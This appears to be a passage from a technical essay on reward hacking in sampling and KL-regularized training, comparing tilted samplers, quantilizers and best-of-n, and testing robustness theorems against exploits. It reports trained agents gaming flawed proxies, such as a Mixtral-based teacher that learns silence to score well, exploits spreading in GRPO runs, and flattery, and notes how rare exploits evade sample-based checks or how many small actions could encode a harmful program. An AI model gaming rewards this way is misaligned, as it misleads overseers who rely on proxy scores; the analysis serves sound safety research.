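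Real training runs are much shorter, and they can miss an exploit entirely. Lyu and colleagues used 256 responses per step for 300 steps, a total of 76,800. An exploit produced at a rate of 0.0001 would appear about eight times in such a run. No exploit spread in their runs without added exploits, so to study how exploits spread, they had to insert some into the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning.

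*SimHack* (2026) found that a policy that hacks more often before training does not necessarily reach the hacking-dominated stage sooner. Even with the same starting policy, changing the learning rate, the task order or the number of responses per prompt could considerably shift when that stage began.

### Sampling without a reference policy

If the target is R(y)/Z, with no reference policy in R, the number of outputs matters as much as their scores. Suppose a task has 10 good strings with a reward of 0.8 each, one exploit with a reward of 1, and 1,000 junk strings with a reward of 0.05 each. The rewards sum to 8 for the good strings, 1 for the exploit and 50 for the junk, so about 85% of samples are junk, even though each junk string scores one-sixteenth as much as a good one.

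The usual remedy is to raise every reward to a power, which favors the higher scores:

| Power | Good strings | Exploit | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 1.7% | 84.7% |
| 3 | 82.0% | 16.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 62.7% | 37.3% | under 0.001% |
| 20 | 10.3% | 89.7% | under 0.001% |

The eighth power removes the junk, but it raises the exploit's share from under 2% to 37%. A power of about 3 gives the best result here. Nobody could choose that power by looking at the proxy reward, because the exploit also counts as a success under it.

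The compromise is impossible for real text because there are too many possible junk strings. If the junk consisted of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible strings of twenty tokens, the reward would have to be raised to a power of about 77 to bring the junk's total weight down to that of the ten good strings. At that power, the exploit would outweigh the ten good strings combined by a factor of about three million.

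*Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Jiralerspong, Derman and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in the search for proteins and molecules. A sampler that has just completed the best possible sequence can either stop or keep adding parts. With B possible parts and room for m more, about B^m longer sequences begin the same way. If each earns at least a small reward, the probability of stopping at the best sequence shrinks exponentially as m grows. The researchers found that in many applications almost all objects do earn a non-negligible reward.

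GFlowNet researchers who work without a reference policy therefore choose fairly sharp targets. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) reports that powers between 3 and 10 are common, and that trained GFlowNets still tend to sample low-reward objects too often. In RNA design experiments, *Exploring Multiple High-Scoring Subspaces in Generative Flow Networks* (2026) found that a power of 1 performed far worse than higher ones. A power of 20 gave the highest average reward on one task, but on a harder task it was unstable and 10 worked best overall. These comparisons measure success by proxy reward, so they can't show how much of the gain came from errors in the reward.

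For language models, researchers multiply the reward by a reference likelihood, because this solves the counting problem at a much lower β. The reference policy gives all the junk strings together only a small probability, however many there are. The number of good strings doesn't matter either. In the three-class example, the good answers have 60% of the reference probability whether there are six wordings or six million.

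Zhu and colleagues start with a target of exp(β · r) and multiply it by the reference model, which they call a prior constraint. For this step they cite earlier GFlowNet work, including *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024). Lee and colleagues train a model to write varied prompts that provoke harmful replies from another model, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. The reward is a classifier's score for the replies multiplied by the reference model's likelihood for the prompt, with a separate temperature for each. They warn that if the classifier has too much weight, the model would probably produce unnatural prompts from spurious modes, which are regions where the classifier's high scores are mistakes. Too much weight on the likelihood would lead it to write natural prompts that don't provoke harmful replies.

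The reference likelihood also suppresses outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. Lee and colleagues list three grammatical prompts with nearly identical classifier scores, but their likelihood terms differ so much that an exact sampler would produce one of them more than e⁵⁷ times as often as either of the others. A likelihood term also doesn't entirely remove the tail of poor outputs. Hu and colleagues found that sampling whole sentences from a language model rarely yields very likely ones, because so many unlikely sentences share the remaining probability. For that task, they used the likelihood as the reward and raised it to a power above 1.

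### What spreading the probability achieves

Spreading probability across outputs protects quality best when an exploit only earns the same reward as good answers. If a judge gives 1 to every answer it accepts and 0 to the rest, accepted answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference policy. Raising β therefore never makes an accepted exploit more likely relative to the correct answers. On the harder problems used by Lyu and colleagues, the untrained policy was right 16.6% of the time. If it also wrote an accepted exploit 2% of the time and the judge made no other mistakes, the exploit's share would level off at 0.02/(0.02 + 0.166), or 11%. At the exploit's natural rate of 0.01%, its share would level off at 0.06%.

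Maximizing reward without a penalty does not limit an exploit's share in this way. Lyu and colleagues trained with GRPO and no KL penalty, using the judge as the only source of reward. Before each run, they measured each known exploit's exposure, which is how often the policy wrote it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the one with the highest exposure took hold first. In several runs another exploit, which the judge accepted more often, later gained ground or took over. An exact sampler at high β would also favor exploits with high exposure, but it would hold each one at a fixed share. This contrast comes from the formula, since Lyu and colleagues did not train a sampler.

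When the exploit scores strictly higher than the good answers, spreading probability across outputs still helps as long as good outputs hold most of the weight. In the string example at the eighth power, having 1,000 good strings instead of 10 would reduce the exploit's share from 37% to 0.6%, while a maximizer would still produce only the exploit. But if the exploit comes in many versions, their combined share grows in the same way. For instance, if a judge accepts any answer containing a certain phrase, there are as many exploits as there are ways to continue the text.

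A low exploit rate can also produce many exploits. At β = 20 in the three-class example, 99% of the answers are good, but a service that produced a million answers a day would send out about 9,000 exploits. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one exploit can do, which the average true reward of 0.79 does not show.

Drawing repeated samples makes such exploits easier to find. At β = 20, a hundred samples have a 60% chance of including at least one exploit, and five hundred have a 99% chance. A reviewer would see the exploit next to good answers with similar scores, which makes the scoring error easier to recognize. With a maximizer, the exploit appears in the first sample, but there are no good answers to compare it with. In either case, the reviewer has to recognize that the exploit is bad without help from the proxy reward.

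For questions with a single final answer, a majority vote among samples can filter out some exploits automatically. Hu and colleagues used such a vote in a classification task, choosing the label that most of the model's ten lines of reasoning supported. Suppose all the good samples agree on one answer and all the exploits agree on another. At β = 40, a single sample is an exploit 33% of the time, but the exploit would win an 11-sample vote only 12% of the time. Above the crossover at β = 43.5, exploits are more likely than good samples, so voting makes the exploit more likely to be chosen. At β = 50, it would win 98% of 11-sample votes.

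## Does the safety argument for quantilizers carry over?

The argument also applies to an exact sampler, but usually with a much weaker guarantee. A quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by proxy reward, so it never makes any output more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Expected harm can't rise by more than the same factor. The corresponding limit for an exact sampler depends on the highest proxy reward that any output could earn, which developers rarely know.

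### The cost bound

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would start from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a human trader might take, rank those actions by expected profit and pick at random from the top 1%.

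A quantilizer constructs its distribution by ranking all outputs from highest to lowest proxy reward and going down the list until their reference probabilities add up to q. Each output above the cutoff gets probability π0(y)/q, and each output below it gets zero. (Outputs tied at the cutoff share the remaining probability.) A program can do this without any training by drawing 1,000 answers from the reference policy, ranking them and returning one of the top ten at random, which makes q equal to 0.01.

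Now let c(y) be any cost that is never negative. The proof of the bound takes three steps:

1. No output gets more than its share under the cap, so π(y) ≤ π0(y)/q.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(y) gives π(y) · c(y) ≤ π0(y) · c(y)/q.
3. Adding up over all outputs gives E[c] under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · E[c] under the reference policy.

The expected value of c under a 0.1-quantilizer is therefore at most 10 times its value under the reference policy, and under a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. The proof doesn't require knowing c, so the bound covers harms that nobody thought to include in the proxy reward. The proof also doesn't depend on how the quantilizer ranks outputs. It uses only the limit on the density ratio π(y)/π0(y), so any policy whose ratio never exceeds some number M satisfies the same bound with M in place of 1/q.

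Suppose the cost is the amount by which the proxy overrates an output, and the proxy never underrates one. If the average overrating under the reference policy is k, the bound guarantees that the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q.

A cap on the density ratio is also necessary for the bound. If a policy made some output y more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy did, and all the harm lay in y, the policy's expected cost would exceed the bound. Among the policies that respect the cap, the quantilizer has the highest expected proxy reward, because it gives the highest-reward output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next highest, until all the probability is assigned. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems to this effect. The theorems prove the quantilizer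 optimal only in the worst case, when the hidden costs could be anywhere. Someone who knows which outputs are harmful can do better by removing them.

### The cap for a sampler

Dividing the tilted distribution by the reference policy leaves

π(y)/π0(y) = exp(β · r(y)) / Z

The ratio is largest for the output with the highest proxy reward, r_max, so the cap is exp(β · r_max)/Z. In the three-class example, an exploit has the highest score, and the reference policy produces it once in 10,000 answers. At β = 20, exp(β · r_max) is 485 million and Z is 5.39 million, so the cap is about 90. A quantilizer with the same cap has q = 1/90, or about 0.011.

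For best-of-n, the cap is n, because the program can return an output y only if y appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n · π0(y).

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyze a policy that replaces the KL penalty with a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared distance of the density ratio from 1. With penalty weight w, the optimal policy is

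π(y) = π0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/w)

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The ratio now rises in a straight line with reward instead of exponentially, and for rewards between 0 and R_max it stays below roughly R_max/w. Huang and colleagues contrast this with exponentially weighted policies, whose largest ratio can be exponentially large even when the average ratio is small.

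| Policy in the three-class example | Largest density ratio | Exploit share | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1 | 0.01% | 0.680 |
| Tilted, β = 20 | 90 | 0.90% | 0.792 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.011 | 90 | 0.90% | 0.793 |
| Best-of-90 | 90 | 0.90% | 0.793 |
| χ² penalty, w = 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.03% | 0.800 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.02% | 0.800 |

With a cap of 90, the sampler, the quantilizer and best-of-n are almost equally good. They all make the top-scoring output, which here is the exploit, about as likely as the cap permits.

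Unlike the tilted distribution, the quantilizer can discard the ordinary answers with a cap far below 90. At q = 0.6, it multiplies the probability of both the good answers and the exploit by 1.67. The tilted distribution at β = 20 multiplies the probability of the good answers by almost the same factor, 1.65, but that of the exploit by 90. A quantilizer applies the same factor to every answer in the top fraction, so an exploit gains nothing from scoring far above the cutoff, whereas in a tilted distribution every extra point of undeserved reward increases the factor.

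KL divergence barely reflects this difference. It is 0.53 for the tilted distribution at β = 20 and 0.51 for the quantilizer at q = 0.6, yet the tilted distribution produces 54 times as many exploits. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so a ratio of 90 on fewer than 1% of outputs adds little to it. The tilted distribution has the highest expected proxy reward possible for its KL divergence, while the quantilizer has the highest possible for its cap. In this example, the tilted distribution's expected proxy reward is about 0.001 higher, entirely because of the exploit.

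#### Caps that nobody can see

The developer of a quantilizer or a best-of-n system chooses the cap directly, and the cap holds however wrong the proxy reward is. The developer of a tilted sampler chooses β, and the cap then depends on r_max and Z. If the developer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guaranteed cap at β = 20 is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Measuring the reference policy's average reward tightens the guarantee, because Z is at least exp(β × that average). In the example, this lowers the guaranteed cap to about 600, still well above the actual cap of 90.

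A cap estimated from samples can be far too low. A batch of 1,000 reference answers has a 90% chance of containing no exploit. The developer would then calculate a largest ratio of about 1.7, which comes from good answers, and miss the exploit, whose ratio is 90.

If the proxy reward has no upper limit, the ratio has none either. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum output length has finitely many outputs, so some output must have the highest score. The ratio therefore has a finite limit, but knowing this doesn't help anyone calculate it. For example, no realistic number of samples from an ordinary language model would have included the high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

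A limit on KL divergence doesn't cap the ratio between an output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy. Suppose an output has a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰. A policy can raise it to 1%, a ratio of 10¹⁸, and scale down everything else in proportion, at a KL divergence of only 0.4. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. They prove that some policies then reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the reference policy, and that a KL penalty doesn't prevent this. The reward models they measured appeared to be light-tailed.

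Adding a likelihood bonus to the reward does not cap the density ratio. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that an agent which maximizes a weighted sum of reward and log-probability tends to always choose the same action. The density ratio of that action is 1/π0(y). For a 100-token answer in which the reference policy gives each token a 50% chance, the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The KL-penalized objective avoids this because it combines the likelihood bonus with an entropy term.

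An approximate sampler can have a better guarantee than an exact one. Soft best-of-n, which Aminian and colleagues study, draws n answers from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(β · r). It approaches the tilted distribution as n grows, but for any finite n its density ratio is at most n, for the same reason as in ordinary best-of-n. At β = 40, an exact sampler produces the exploit 33% of the time, while soft best-of-10 produces it at most 0.1% of the time because the exploit is rarely among the ten candidates.

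### What the reference policy has to provide

Every version of the bound multiplies the reference policy's own expected harm, so the guarantee is only as good as that starting point.

Plain reward-proportional sampling, with no reference policy in the reward, has no trusted starting point. It could still formally be compared with a uniform distribution over all strings. If ten billion of the roughly 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty tokens were acceptable answers to a prompt, a sampler that always gave an acceptable answer would need a density ratio of at least 10⁸⁴ relative to the uniform distribution. Multiplying this ratio by the fraction of strings that are harmful bounds the probability of a harmful output at the number of harmful strings divided by ten billion. That bound is below 1 only if there are fewer harmful strings than acceptable ones, and a uniform distribution gives no reason to expect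 that. A language model trained on human text at least makes many harmful outputs rarer than their number would suggest.

The reference policy doesn't make all reward hacks rare. If it flatters the user in 5% of its answers and the proxy reward ranks flattery highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will always flatter, and even q = 0.6 would raise the flattery rate to 8.3%. With a cap of 90 on the probability ratio, the bound on the flattery rate is 450%, which rules nothing out.

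Checking the reference policy for rare harms takes many samples. If a reviewer finds no exploits in n random samples, the usual rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 clean samples, the rate could still be 0.3%, and with a cap of 90, the rate after optimization could reach 27%. Keeping that bound under 1% at the same confidence would take 27,000 clean samples. At q = 0.6, where the cap is about 1.7, 500 would be enough.

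The guarantee about true reward also requires a limit on how much the proxy can underrate outputs. Suppose half of the reference policy's actions had hidden benefits worth 1,000 and the other half had hidden harms worth 1,000. The average hidden effect would be zero, so the reference policy would look safe. But a quantilizer with q = 0.5 whose proxy favored the harmful half would lose 1,000 on average. Carey proves that if hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If only the harms have a limit, either imitation or maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing. A tilted sampler has the same problem, since it can also keep the harmful half and drop the other.

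Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of recorded human play. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but earned its proxy reward for leaning forward, and the reward maximizer leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the maximizer got a high proxy score and a low true one, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. That guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, and these networks, trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings, only approximated one.

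### Small steps multiply

The cap has to apply to all of a system's actions taken together. If the density ratio for each token is at most 1.01, the ratio for a 2,000-token answer can still reach 1.01²⁰⁰⁰, or about 440 million.

Selecting text in pieces has the same effect. In blockwise best-of-n, a program draws n candidates for the next block of text, keeps the best one and continues from there. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most the average number of blocks times the bound for a single block. The single-block bound is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for n = 4. For an answer with 100 blocks, the bound on the divergence is therefore 64, and the cap on the density ratio rises from 4 to 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰.

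A tilted distribution over whole answers avoids this problem, because β multiplies a single score for the whole answer. FlowRL's length adjustment brings the problem back, because the cap of its exact solution grows exponentially with length.

Over many answers, the limit on total harm depends on how the harms combine. If the total harm of ten answers is the sum of ten separate harms, a cap of 90 on each answer still limits the total to 90 times the reference level. If the harm depends on the combination, as when ten innocuous messages together make up a malicious program, the cap rises to 90¹⁰, or about 3 × 10¹⁹.

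According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, among other situations. In an extreme case, a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy chooses by coin flip. The density ratio for any single trade is at most 2. But a million trades can encode any million-bit program, and if another computer recorded the trades as ones and zeros and ran the result, the harm could be enormous. Ranking complete sequences of trades would cap the density ratio at 1/q for the whole sequence, but it would require evaluating entire plans in advance, which is much harder than choosing one action at a time.

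### When the reference policy is an imitation

A language model's reference policy is a learned approximation of human behavior. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to such an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates.

Suppose a demonstrator never presses a certain button, but an imitator trained on limited data presses it 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator is only 0.005, and training the imitator keeps this number small. But training doesn't limit how far a new policy can diverge from the demonstrator while staying close to the imitator. A new policy that also presses the button 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the demonstrator. A quantilizer based on the imitator has the same problem, and with a cap of 90 it could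 press the button 45% of the time.

#### The theorem

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an idealized imitator. It considers every computer program that could have generated the demonstrator's actions, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. The theorem says that after any event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns close to the maximum reward and has only a limited KL divergence from this imitator. The argument runs as follows:

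1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator well, and add an instruction: once the new event has occurred, stop imitating and pursue high reward.
2. The training data contains no example of the event, so the original program and the modified one fit it equally well. The modified program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, and therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
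3. When the event occurs, a policy that switches to pursuing reward diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits, however long it continues.

Δ is the length of code needed to describe the reward function, the event, and a number that combines the target reward with the history so far, plus a constant for running the search. It doesn't depend on how cautious the demonstrator was. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

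The theorem is most worrying when KL divergence from the imitator is only loosely constrained. If the extra code took 200 bits, the switch would add up to 139 nats of KL divergence (the unit for natural logarithms, which are used throughout). The imitator might make that switch with a probability as low as 2⁻²⁰⁰, and a quantilizer with a cap of 90 could raise this only to 90 × 2⁻²⁰⁰. A modest cap therefore still protects against behavior that is very unlikely under the imitator, but it offers less protection when the behavior is simple enough for the imitator to produce with reasonable probability.

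#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent with PPO to write a teacher's lines in a conversation while the original Mixtral wrote the student's. The proxy reward was how positive the student's replies sounded to a separate sentiment classifier. The agent's outputs could diverge from Mixtral's by a total of at most 10 or 20 nats, depending on the run, over a 256-token episode. The agent's architecture enforced the limit because a constant penalty per token had proved hard to tune.

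The agents learned to say nothing. When the agent, as teacher, was silent, the student was silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, the original Mixtral also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies in the episode. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

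A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to making a behavior e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They conclude that the agent was probably further from human behavior than it was from Mixtral. When episodes were longer but the total budget was the same, the share of empty lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower.

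The experiment confirms only part of the theory. Silence was simple and scored well, but the experiment does not show that high-reward behavior is simple in general, which the theorem also requires. The researchers also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because the agent had not learned to earn much reward. The result is still relevant to samplers because, for single answers, the policy with the highest proxy reward at a given KL divergence from the reference policy is a tilted distribution. An exact sampler would therefore earn at least as much of the flawed reward as PPO at the same divergence.

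#### A pessimistic imitator

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, called a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. For example, suppose one model assigns 70% to sending a file and 30% to waiting, while another assigns 60% to sending, 30% to waiting and 10% to deleting. The imitator then sends the file with probability 60%, waits with probability 30%, never deletes it, and asks a human for help with the remaining 10%.

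The theory guarantees with high probability that a large enough set of plausible models includes the true demonstrator. When it does, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the demonstrator's. The KL divergence of any policy from this imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second. An action the demonstrator would never take still has a pessimistic probability of zero. The same inequality would repair the quantilizer's bound, because a policy that never exceeds 1/q times the pessimistic probabilities never exceeds 1/q times the demonstrator's.

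Nobody has built such an imitator for language. The exact version is impossible to compute. One possible substitute is a group of separately trained models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. The imitator would also sometimes have to stop and ask, though in theory it would do so less and less often.

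A more practical method applies pessimism to the reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the proxy score of answers that look unlike the reference policy's typical output, then runs best-of-n on the adjusted scores. This should penalize strange text that the reward model overrates. It would do little to reduce flattery, because flattery is already typical of the reference policy's output.

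### Is a quantilizer just a weak optimizer?

Some critics argue that quantilization only limits how many bits of choice an optimizer has. A strategy that takes n bits to describe turns up about once in 2ⁿ random programs, so a quantilizer that samples from the best 2⁻ⁿ of random programs should do about as well as a perfect optimizer whose strategy must fit into n bits. Conversely, an optimizer needs only about n bits to pick a program in the top 2⁻ⁿ from a long pseudorandom list. On this view, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q has log₂(1/q) bits of optimization, and safety researchers had already found limiting an AI's output an unsatisfying way to control it.

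The equivalence holds for random programs, but the number of bits measures only how strongly a system selects, and the danger also depends on what it selects from. A cap of 90 amounts to 6.5 bits, enough to choose one item out of 90. If the items are answers that a careful person might have written, a harmful one can be chosen only if it was already among them. MIRI addresses a similar worry, that a system that accepts any good enough result might build a maximizer to get one. It notes that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under its reference distribution.

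The objection still has some force when the reference policy is a learned imitator in an unfamiliar situation. There, Cohen and colleagues' imitator gives weight to any strategy with a short enough description, much as a distribution over random programs does. The objection also applies to hard tasks. If only one in a billion of the reference policy's outputs solves a problem, a quantilizer that solves it reliably needs q of about one in a billion, so the bound allows about a billion times the reference policy's expected harm.

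## What do the robustness theorems guarantee?

The theorems guarantee a sampler a minimum true reward when the proxy's errors are small or rare enough, and they guarantee the same minimum to a maximizer with a KL penalty. Hu and colleagues cited a theorem on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning to support their claim about misspecified rewards. For text, that theorem covers only proxies that score outputs too low, but reward hacking comes from outputs that the proxy scores too high.

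### The theorem behind the claim

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximizes expected reward plus an entropy bonus, so it favors policies that spread out their probability. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved that this objective equals the policy's reward in a worst case. For a single prompt, whole answers and a bonus with weight 1, their Theorem 4.1 becomes

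min over r̃ in the set of E_π[r̃] = E_π[r] + H(π)

Here r is the training reward, H(π) is the policy's entropy, and the set contains every alternative reward r̃ that satisfies

log of the sum over y of exp(r(y) − r̃(y)) ≤ ε

for a suitable constant ε. Imagine an adversary who replaces r with the member of the set that is worst for the policy. The policy still earns its maximum-entropy objective. So if the true reward is in the set, the training objective is a floor under the true reward.

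When an agent acts in many steps, the constraint averages over the situations the policy visits, so the set depends on the policy. The adversary can make its largest changes where the agent goes most often. Eysenbach and Levine stress that robustness requires a relatively large weight on entropy. They also warn that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

That warning is easiest to understand from one of their examples, in which two actions have rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy picks the first action 73% of the time, so its average reward is 1.73. Adding its entropy of 0.58 gives the theorem's guarantee of 2.31, which is higher than the reward for either action. The guarantee can be this high because the original reward is not in the set, and the worst reward that is in the set, r − log π, equals 2.31 for both actions.

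The same thing happens with text. For discrete outputs, the theorem's equality holds only if ε is zero, since any other value would shift the minimum by ε. The exponentials must then add up to at most 1, so none can exceed 1, and r̃(y) can't be lower than r(y) for any output. An exploit's true reward is below its proxy reward, so the set excludes every true reward under which some output is an exploit. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that a policy trained with an entropy bonus is robust only to increases in reward.

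Eysenbach and Levine's experiments don't fill this gap. On four simulated control tasks, they scored policies with the worst-case reward r − log π, and only maximum-entropy training did well. But the average of r − log π is the maximum-entropy objective, so the test scored every method on an objective that only one had been trained to maximize. Their tests with changed surroundings are more informative. In one, a robot had to put a peg in a hole, and the researchers moved the hole by 1.5 or 2 centimeters. The maximum-entropy policy had learned many routes and still succeeded, while the standard policy always took the same route and failed. Variety helps there because the change blocks some routes and leaves others open. Unlike a moved hole, however, an exploit attracts the policy, because its high score makes a sampler choose it more often.

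An earlier paper, Eysenbach and Levine's *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), has a result that fits sampling better. It concerns an agent that doesn't know which outcome is wanted and keeps trying until it succeeds. If a cookie is in the left jar with probability 80% and in the right jar with probability 20%, an agent that always opens the left jar has a 20% chance of never finding it. An agent that chooses in proportion to those probabilities needs two tries on average. The best policy chooses in proportion to their square roots, opening the left jar two-thirds of the time, and needs 1.8 tries on average. Random choice therefore helps under uncertainty, but only if the agent has accurate beliefs about what is wanted and some way to recognize success. A reward model that confidently overrates an exploit doesn't provide accurate beliefs.

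### A guarantee with a reference policy

Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty gives a guarantee that covers overrated outputs. Let e(y) be the proxy's error, which is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The derivation has four steps:

1. For any function f, define a tilted distribution π_f(y) = π0(y) · exp(f(y)) / E_π0[exp(f)].
2. A KL divergence is never negative, so KL(π‖π_f) ≥ 0. Writing it out gives
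 E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(f)]
3. Set f = β · e and divide by β:
 E_π[e] ≤ (1/β) · KL(π‖π0) + (1/β) · log E_π0[exp(β · e)]
4. The true reward is the proxy reward minus the error, so
 E_π[true] ≥ E_π[r] − (1/β) · KL(π‖π0) − (1/β) · log E_π0[exp(β · e)]

Step 2 is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, a standard result in probability theory. The first two terms in step 4 are the KL-penalized objective J, which the tilted distribution maximizes. The last term accounts for the proxy's errors. It depends on how often the reference policy produces overrated outputs and how overrated they are, but not on the trained policy. An exact sampler and a fully trained maximizer with the same KL penalty therefore both have the best guarantee of this form.

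Training that stops short of the optimum has a lower guarantee. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest expected reward possible at each KL divergence on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n came close to this limit, but PPO and GRPO stayed well below it, even after an extensive search over training settings.

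Brekelmans and colleagues describe the rewards for which the charge is zero or less, meaning E_π0[exp(β · e)] ≤ 1. Under this condition, the proxy can overrate some outputs if it underrates others enough. In the two-action example with a uniform reference policy, the optimal policy is the same as before, but the guarantee falls from 2.31 to 1.62. In the worst case, both actions are now worth 1.62, so the proxy overrates the first by 0.38 and underrates the second by 0.62.

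Eysenbach and Levine found in 2021 that a larger weight on entropy shrinks the set of rewards their theorem covers, although large weights worked better in their experiments. The reference policy also resolves this discrepancy, because Brekelmans and colleagues show that with it, a stronger penalty enlarges the set, as one would expect.

If a proxy overrates some outputs and never underrates any, however, every exponential is at least 1 and the charge is always positive. The three-class example from the earlier sections is a case of this. Its exploit has a reference probability of 0.0001 and an error of 1, and the other answers have no error, so the charge is

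(1/β) · log(0.9999 + 0.0001 · exp(β))

At β = 5, the logarithm is 0.0146 and the amount subtracted from the objective J is 0.003. J is 0.726, so the guarantee is about 0.72, close to the sampler's true reward of 0.76. At β = 20, J is 0.775 but the amount subtracted is 0.539, so the guarantee drops to about 0.24, while the true reward is 0.79.

| β | Actual true reward | Guarantee from step 4 | Guarantee with the best γ |
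|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

The reference policy earns 0.68 before training. Above about β = 9, the guarantee from step 4 is lower than that, so it no longer shows that training helped. The guarantee's deduction for reward error stays small only while β times the error is below log(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the reference policy. For this exploit, that threshold is log(10,000), or about 9.2. Above it, the deduction rises toward the full error, as if the sampler produced only exploits.

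The inequality in step 3 holds with any positive number γ in place of β, whatever β the sampler uses. The last column uses the γ that gives the best guarantee. For the sampler at β = 20, this is γ = 6.9, which raises the guarantee from 0.24 to 0.71. Much of the apparent collapse therefore comes from using the sampler's own β in the inequality.

When exploits are common, the guarantee is weak for every choice of γ. Suppose the exploit is a flattering answer that the reference policy gives 5% of the time, and ordinary answers make up the other 35%. At β = 5, step 4 guarantees 0.33 and the best γ guarantees 0.55. The reference policy would earn 0.655 and the sampler would earn 0.64, so training would have made the answers slightly worse.

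Developers also need to know the charge to use the guarantee. If they estimated it from 1,000 reference answers, the sample would probably not include the exploit, and their estimate would be zero. At β = 40, they would then calculate a guarantee of about 0.79 for a sampler whose true reward is 0.53.

### Exact gains and correlated proxies

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact formula. The change in true reward from the reference policy to the tilted distribution equals the covariance between an output's true reward and its density ratio, computed under the reference policy. Tilting helps if better outputs tend to have higher ratios. At β = 20, good answers have a ratio of 1.65 and ordinary ones a ratio of 0.004, and together these raise the true reward by 0.11. The exploit has a ratio of 90, but it is so rare that it has little effect at this stage.

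The formula can be estimated from reference samples alone, but only by someone who can score them for true reward, and it misses rare exploits just as the estimated charge does. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that, for bounded rewards, the loss from training on the proxy instead of the true reward is at most

C · (standard deviation of true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

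with both quantities measured under the reference policy. The constant C depends on β and can be large. In the three-class example, the root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet at β = 40 the sampler loses 0.27 compared with one that uses the true reward. C would have to be at least 180 to allow for that.

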